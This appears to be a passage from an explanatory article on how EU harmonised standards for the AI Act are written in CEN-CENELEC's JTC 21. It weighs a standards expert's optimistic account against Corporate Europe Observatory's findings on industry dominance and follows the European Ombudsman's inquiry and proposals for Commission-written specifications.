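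In March, while the lawmakers were still negotiating, Wazir had listed this as one of the Omnibus's tasks on a slide for the Vienna conference: "Konkrete Termine für den AI Act festlegen" ("set concrete dates for the AI Act"). She did not write there whether she thought a delay was a good idea. On another slide, she noted that many companies were waiting to see what would happen. A fixed date gives them a reason to stop waiting.

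The 2 December 2027 date is now firm, but the bias standard is still a draft. If it takes as long from here as the quality management standard did, a company that makes recruitment software will have about a month between the standard's citation and that date. That is far too short to redesign a testing procedure, so a careful company will have to start from the draft and accept that some of its requirements may change.

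## How Wazir describes the process, and the case against it

Wazir's longest public account of standard-setting is her interview with MOSTLY AI. The transcript is undated but probably from early 2023, since she and the host treat ChatGPT as new and the AI Act as unfinished. Wazir said that AI was developing fast, with a lot of money behind it, while standards were "obviously lagging behind" and always had to catch up. She hoped the experts would produce a good framework and keep improving it, and expected the new law to give them "the extra motivation" to keep pace.

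She reasoned the same way about companies. Many don't want to disclose how they manage risk and quality, partly because they would have to admit doing too little. If the law doesn't require this work, she said, nobody should be surprised when companies save the money. But because the Act relies mostly on self-assessment, with certification only in special cases, she also looked to other pressures, such as liability rules, mandatory reporting on social and environmental impact, and watchdog groups that expose failures.

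In July 2024 Wazir spoke at a workshop on small companies' problems with the Act. In her slides, she summed up these companies' needs as "Clear", "Simple" and "Effective". A small company first has to find out whether the Act covers its product, and then what it has to do. Caetano and Amirabdollahian, in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation*, summarise her talk and add a problem that she only hinted at in the slides. Small companies often build on components from other firms, but they have no clear guidance on what they may demand from those suppliers. For example, a recruitment start-up that uses another company's language model may need information about the training data that only the supplier has. Wazir advised companies to start from the quality checks they already have and then ask what is new about AI. She expected standards to help with testing, communication and the division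 of responsibilities.

Wazir makes the most optimistic case in her undated fellowship reports for StandICT.eu. She wrote them for a funder that asks about benefits to small firms and society, so they naturally stress the benefits. She argues that standards save small firms research work and help auditors and regulators by getting developers to work more systematically. She also wants the bias standard to help developers whom the Act doesn't cover, and thinks quality and fairness could become a selling point for European AI. She writes that experienced colleagues taught her how standardisation works, and that it is now "my turn to give back" by helping newcomers.

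In March 2026, Wazir spoke at the Vienna Chamber of Labour about how prepared companies and authorities were. According to her slides, many companies were waiting, but a market in advice and tools for responsible AI was developing, and testing and certification bodies were building a great deal of expertise. Her own company is part of that market, so she can observe it closely but also has an interest in its growth.

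She was less positive about the authorities that are supposed to check products. Many member states had not yet named theirs, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. The authorities were a mixture of data protection, telecoms and sector regulators, with little knowledge of AI, few resources and little infrastructure. This matters more because of the self-assessment she had described three years earlier. If a company checks its own system and the authority has nobody who can recheck it, much of the protection depends on what the standard requires. The presumption of conformity also makes the authority's job harder.

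### Who sits on the committee?

Critics mainly object that companies have too much influence over the standards they will have to follow. The best-known evidence is a count published in early 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog. Its article *Bias baked in* identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The article does not assign the other 29, about a fifth, to any of these groups.

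CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others named in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership. There is probably some bias in who reports their membership, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee. The researchers, however, saw no reason to expect such a bias.

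The categories are also broad. The technical head of a small Viennese firm that advises on responsible AI would count towards the 55%, just like an employee of Microsoft. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, about 13 people, worked for US corporations, the same number as came from civil society. So the count is decent evidence that industry had a majority, but it does not show that large technology companies dominate the committee.

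Corporate Europe Observatory bases that claim on interviews with more than ten people, several of them anonymous. One interviewee recalled that seven people from different countries raised their hands, gave very similar opinions, and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described something similar on the record. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm can join only the German one.

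The figures for national committees may matter more, because these committees decide how their country votes. Some committees publish their membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory did not have to rely on LinkedIn. In France, industry made up more than half the committee and civil society 4%. In the United Kingdom, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and Microsoft co-hosted a plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024. A head of delegation, a role Wazir has also held, must present the position agreed at home, but usually has the time to take an active part in forming it. The investigation gives no figures for Austria.

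Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), supports the point about resources with separate interviews of JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society are often frustrated because they struggle to find the time and money. The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they have. This part of the case is hard to dispute because the critics, an academic and the chair all agree on it.

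Large companies don't always get the standards they want. An expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said US technology companies pushed hard for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to be the Act's quality management standard. They failed, but the dispute delayed the start of work on JTC 21's own standard by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was the aim.

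### The Commission's answer and the committee's survey

When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about these findings, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. But in its reply to the European Ombudsman a year later, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The new figure comes from a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group ran in spring 2025. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible people responded, which is a good response rate, but ETUC warns that the answers may not be representative. If 74 respondents, the smallest possible majority, were from outside industry and all 49 people who did not respond were from industry, people from outside industry would make up 38% of those eligible. Corporate Europe Observatory counted at most 45% from outside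 companies and consultancies, so the two results can both be true. The definitions may also differ, since a self-employed consultant could tick "independent" in the survey but appear as a consultancy in Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

The Commission also defends industry's role in principle, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know how the products work, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve industry, but the people on whom the systems are used also need a representative with enough time to read the drafts.

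The EU pays for some of that. On average it gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. The funding has given them some influence, since Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. But none of the four has a vote, and the Commission accepts that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

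Wazir's fellowships are another form of public support. StandICT.eu's payments average roughly €7,800 per expert. This can cover travel and some working time for someone from a start-up, but it would not pay for the kind of team that Gornet found at large companies.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she explained that the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission had told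 the complainant that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the standards bodies produced it, which Anjinho found hard to reconcile with the case law.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It would also do the final assessment of the AI standards itself instead of using outside consultants. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The bias standard could have difficulty meeting these criteria if it lets each company choose its own measure of fairness.

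The Commission was less forthcoming about openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That objection to the ban is fair, but a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission's only response on this point was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

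In April, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important questions about transparency remained, and she asked for a meeting. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways to make the bodies' procedures more transparent.

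The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so her decision does not judge JTC 21. Her suggestions will work only if the Commission presses the two bodies to change and they agree.

### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, would take some subjects away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would continue to handle product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety. Where the interests of providers and other people conflict, or the subject is politically contested, the Commission would preside over the drafting of common specifications. These are technical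 rules it can adopt under Article 41 of the AI Act in place of a harmonised standard. Bias would clearly belong on this second track.

Under the proposal, a body with a public mandate would choose between measures of fairness, but this might not reduce corporate influence much. The Commission's own AI Office organised the drafting of the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. Much therefore depends on how the Commission would select and fund the participants, and Yeung and Shaw say the procedure still needs to be worked out.

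For now, the Commission doesn't plan to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, and that it would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard failed its assessment.

Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI instead. She argues that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by staying general, and so repeat ethical principles that companies cannot apply directly. A standard for recruitment software alone could at least define "qualified" and specify which groups a company must compare. This approach would not make the committee more representative, and the EU would need many more standards from experts who are already short of time.

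### Where Wazir and her committee's critics agree

Wazir and the critics agree that small organisations lack time and money, but she is mostly concerned with small firms that have to apply a standard, while the critics are mostly concerned with small firms and charities that want to help write one. Both can be right, because a standard could save a start-up months of research and still suit a multinational better if the multinational's experts had more say in the text. Wazir's help for newcomers addresses part of the problem the critics describe. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents, and that some colleagues had twenty years' experience of the rules.

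They differ more over industry's contribution. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that standards build on practices from industry and research, which she seemed to regard as a strength. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, sees industry's contribution as a risk. He said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. He also doubts that following a standard will prevent discrimination, since the harm may remain even after a company completes every step.

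Accounts of the international committees also differ. In the interview, Wazir said ISO's experts were producing the standards that she hoped would support the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources consider ISO even more dominated by large companies than JTC 21, and consumer groups and unions have no automatic right to take part in it. Wazir's work as an editor shows that someone from a small firm can have a leading role in an international project, but one case is little evidence of how common this is.

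In the interview, her slides and her fellowship reports, Wazir does not comment on the share of corporate experts in JTC 21, the secrecy about its members, common specifications or the measures of October 2025. The committee's code of conduct may explain some of this, because it restricts what participants may reveal about one another, but it would not stop her from giving an opinion on common specifications. She came closest to the subject of secrecy when she told MOSTLY AI that a dataset's documentation should show who collected the data and who paid for it. Corporate Europe Observatory wants similar information about the people who write standards, but Wazir has not said whether she agrees.
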